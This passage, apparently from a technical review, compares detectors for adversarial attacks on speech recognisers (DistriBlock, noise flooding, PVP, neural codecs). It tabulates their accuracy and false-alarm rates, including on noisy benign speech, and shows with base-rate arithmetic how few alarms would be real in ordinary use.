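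The simplest version of the detector fits a bell curve to one score from benign recordings and flags any recording whose score falls too far from the curve's center. Another version combines several of these single-score detectors by majority vote. A third feeds all the scores to a small neural network trained on 80 targeted attacks and 80 benign recordings.

Pizarro and colleagues tested seven recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 benign and 100 adversarial recordings for each attack. They also ran two other detectors, noise flooding and temporal dependency. Temporal dependency transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the start of the full transcript.

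The table gives the average AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The word error rates compare each transcript with the recogniser's own output on the clean recording.

| Attack | WER caused | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock, one score | DistriBlock, neural network |
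|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (Carlini and Wagner) | – | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Optimised non-targeted noise | 90–126% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Genetic algorithm | 18–44% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Removal of some frequencies | 41–74% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Every detector did worse on the non-targeted attacks than on the targeted one. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that the genetic attack was hard to detect because it changed little of the text. That can't be the full explanation, because optimised noise caused the most errors and was still harder for DistriBlock to detect than missing frequencies. An optimiser that maximises the recogniser's loss can make it assign high probability to the wrong words, whereas removing part of the sound mostly gives it less information.

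Removing frequencies is the attack most like loud random noise here, because it damages the speech without using the recogniser's gradients. DistriBlock would therefore probably flag many recordings at −6 dB, although Pizarro and colleagues didn't test this.

The detector is less useful in practice than these averages suggest. The researchers required each threshold to catch at least half of the attacks and, if possible, kept the false positive rate below 1%. On targeted attacks, the neural network version labelled 92.6% of recordings correctly, with a false positive rate of about 1%. On the three non-targeted attacks, its false positive rate averaged 15%, and the other versions averaged between 41% and 49%.

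The test sets were half benign and half adversarial, so the accuracy and the false positive rate f also give the defence rate:

defence rate = 2 · accuracy − (1 − f)

The neural network's accuracy on non-targeted attacks was 69.1%, and it caught about 53% of them. The most accurate voting version had an accuracy of 73.5% and caught about 89%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of benign recordings, even though the benign recordings in these tests were clean.

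### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

More recent detectors have mostly been tested on targeted attacks. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and Jensen (2024) used a diffusion model, a generative model that adds noise to a signal and then reconstructs it. They report high accuracy on sentences from Common Voice, but only for targeted white-box attacks.

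*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, from March 2026, tests whether rounding inside the recogniser changes the transcript. The recogniser transcribes a recording three times, once with 32-bit numbers and once with each of two 16-bit formats. The detector calculates the word error rate between each pair of transcripts and averages the three results. For example, if two formats give "turn on the heating" and the third gives "turn off the heating", two of the three pairs have a word error rate of 25%, so the score is about 17%. The detector then compares this score with the usual range for benign speech.

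On targeted attacks, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two older kinds of recogniser but only 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper. DistriBlock did better on Whisper, at 0.94 to 0.99, but it needs the full list of probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. PVP needs only the transcripts. On one recogniser, it took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding.

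PVP would probably miss many attacks that use loud random noise. An optimised perturbation may work in one number format and fail in another, because the attacker tuned it to the first. Random noise isn't tuned to any format, so the three transcripts could all be wrong in nearly the same way. That agreement would also mean fewer false alarms on noisy streets. But a recogniser that scores two words almost equally might switch between them after a tiny rounding difference, so only a test on noisy speech could show how often PVP misses these attacks.

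### Noisy speech without an attacker

To find out whether a detector can distinguish attacks from ordinary noise, a researcher has to include benign recordings with noise in the test. Few have done so:

| Study | Non-targeted attacks | Benign speech with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018 | Not separately | No |
| Hussain and colleagues, 2021 | One kind | No |
| Nielsen and Tan, 2022 | No | Yes |
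| Pizarro and colleagues, 2023 | Three kinds | Yes, but only against targeted attacks |
| *PVP*, 2026 | No | No |

None of these studies compared non-targeted attacks with noisy benign speech, which is the comparison that matters most for recordings like Zeng and colleagues'.

DistriBlock performed fairly well in the comparison its developers did run, which added recorded background noise and room echoes to the benign recordings. The additions raised the recognisers' word error rates, for instance from 3.1% to 11.9% for one English system and from 15.7% to 31.7% for the Italian one. The AUROC of the single-score detector on targeted attacks fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. DistriBlock therefore doesn't automatically flag mild noise as an attack. But the recognisers still got most words right, and they had been trained on speech with added noise, which probably helped keep their predictions confident.

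Noise flooding even improved on the noisy recordings, from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, probably because it measures an absolute amount of noise. If a recording already contains noise with sample values in the thousands, adding another 50 makes almost no difference. It therefore takes more added noise to change the answer, which makes the recording look safer. For the same reason, noise flooding could easily miss a recording in which loud noise was the attack.

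Another kind of detector checks the audio for traces of the attack, without using the transcript. Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, trained a neural network to find these traces in half-second pieces of audio. Optimised noise stands out most at high frequencies, where speech has little energy, so they used features that describe those frequencies in detail. On clean recordings, these features raised the AUROC for white-box targeted attacks from 0.94 to 0.98.

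They then mixed the same kinds of noise into both the benign and the adversarial recordings. The table gives the best AUROC from the five sets of features they tried:

| Added noise | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a bus | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Speech-shaped noise | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Babble | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| City square | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Kitchen | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
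| Cafeteria | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Each network was tested on the same type and level of noise it had trained on, which favored the networks. Even so, they did little better than guessing in kitchen or cafeteria noise at 0 dB. Added noise can also destroy a hidden command, so some of the attacks may have stopped working, which would make those recordings less useful for testing a detector.

Because both sets contained noise, the network had to detect the optimised signal underneath it rather than label every noisy recording an attack. If the attack had consisted only of random noise, the two sets would have differed only in their labels, and no detector could have achieved an AUROC above 0.5 on average.

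The best evidence that detectors mistake difficult audio for attacks comes from *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* by Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018). They altered single-word recordings in six ways, including compression and filtering, and checked whether the recogniser's output changed. Their most effective detector flagged a recording if at least two of the six alterations changed the output. It had a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 91.2%.

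The researchers also found that the recogniser had correctly identified only 40.4% of the benign words that the detector flagged, compared with 92.7% of those it didn't flag. Combined with the detector's precision and recall, these figures imply that it flagged about 35% of the benign words that the recogniser got wrong but only about 3% of those the recogniser got right.

Rajaratnam and colleagues didn't check what made the flagged recordings difficult. Possible causes include noise, an unusual accent or a badly cut recording. People whose speech a recogniser handles poorly might therefore get more false alarms.

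Like MVP-Ears, such systems may be more useful for checking transcripts than for identifying attackers. Pizarro and colleagues mention earlier work that used one of DistriBlock's statistics, the average change in the probabilities from step to step, to monitor how well recognisers performed in noise.

### How many alarms would be real

The consequences of false alarms depend on how common attacks are. Let a be the share of recordings that are attacks, d the defence rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

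a · d / (a · d + (1 − a) · f)

For a detector like MVP-Ears, with a defence rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, only 1.8% of alarms are real if one recording in 1,000 is an attack.

Noisy benign speech makes this worse. If one benign recording in ten comes from a noisy place and the detector flags 90% of those, the overall false positive rate rises to 13.5%. The table compares this with the rates from the published tests, still assuming one attack per 1,000 recordings:

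| Case | Attacks caught per 100,000 recordings | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% defence rate, 5% false positives | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| The same, with one benign recording in ten noisy | 90 | about 13,500 | 0.7% |
| Noise flooding on single words | 94 | about 7,900 | 1.2% |
| DistriBlock's neural network on non-targeted attacks | 53 | about 15,000 | 0.4% |
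| DistriBlock's voting version on non-targeted attacks | 89 | about 42,000 | 0.2% |

Noise flooding has a precision of 91.8% in a test where almost half of the recordings are attacks. That mix is convenient for comparing detectors, but attacks are much rarer in ordinary use, where the same detector's precision drops to about 1.2%.

For half of the alarms to be real at a 90% defence rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Most of these studies couldn't have measured such a low rate. Even if a detector flags none of 100 benign recordings, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.09%, a study would need about 3,300 benign recordings with no false alarms, and some of those recordings should come from noisy places.

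How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. If a voice assistant only asks the user to repeat a command, a 5% false positive rate means one unnecessary request for every 20 legitimate commands, which is annoying but tolerable. If each alarm locks an account or goes to a security team, nearly all of the lockouts or investigations would be needless.

### Measuring the noise or asking again

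For loud noise, a simple estimate of the SNR might work about as well as any of these detectors. The software measures the average power during pauses, when it hears only noise, and the average power while the person is speaking, when it hears both. The difference between the two is the power of the speech:

SNR = 10 · log10((P_speaking − P_pause) / P_pause)

At an SNR of 10 dB, the recording is about 10.4 dB louder during speech than during pauses. At −6 dB, it is only about 1 dB louder, so the software may have trouble finding the pauses and can't reliably estimate the exact SNR. It doesn't need the exact value just to flag recordings below, say, 5 dB. Steady noise is the easiest to measure, and babble is harder because its level changes and the speaker's pauses contain other people's speech.

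This check is fast, works in any language and doesn't require a second transcript, but it ignores how accurately the recogniser transcribes noisy speech. In de Oliveira and colleagues' test, NVIDIA's Parakeet got 95% of the words right at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB, so rejecting audio based on noise level alone would discard many good transcripts. A detector that checks the transcript's stability could do better, because it responds to signs that recognition is failing.

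Measuring the noise doesn't help against quiet optimised perturbations. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, added random noise and optimised non-targeted noise to the same 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, with the same limit on the size of each sample. These are the word error rates for Whisper's base model, which got 5.3% of the words wrong on the clean recordings:

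| Largest allowed change (full scale = 1) | Random noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% |

At the 0.001 limit, the SNR is probably around 40 dB for typical speech. The optimised noise can be up to about 5 dB stronger than the random noise, because its samples tend to be at the limit while random samples are spread out below it. Both are still quieter than the background noise in many ordinary recordings, so any SNR threshold strict enough to flag this attack would also flag a large share of normal users.

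The stability test suits this case much better. Prescott and colleagues passed the audio through neural codecs, programs that compress sound and reconstruct it. At the 0.001 limit, one codec reduced Whisper's word error rate under attack from 38.5% to 8.9%. With random noise of the same size, error rates after the codecs were about the same as on clean speech. The researchers used the codecs to repair transcripts, but a large change in the transcript after compression could also be used to flag an attack. Attackers who know how a detector or defence works can often adapt to it, and most of the codecs' advantage at their best settings disappeared when the attack took the compression into account.

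Asking the user to repeat the command works well when the noise is temporary, such as a passing lorry. A steady fan will probably spoil the second attempt too, but the user can at least hear it. With quiet optimised noise, the user has no reason to suspect anything except the recogniser. The system also has to detect when it should ask, and it can't do so from a low noise level or a fluent transcript.

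Repeating the speech could defeat noise computed for one recording, because the second attempt never sounds exactly the same. It wouldn't reliably defeat a signal that works on any speech. The non-targeted attack in *GhostPrefix* (October 2026) puts the same sound, about one second long, before any speech. Added directly to audio files, it gave an average word error rate of 118%. The speech contains no added noise, so an SNR measured while the person is talking would look normal. An attacker could also play the sound again before the second attempt. The user might not connect it with the failure, because *GhostPrefix* shapes it to resemble everyday sounds such as a notification tone or a car horn.
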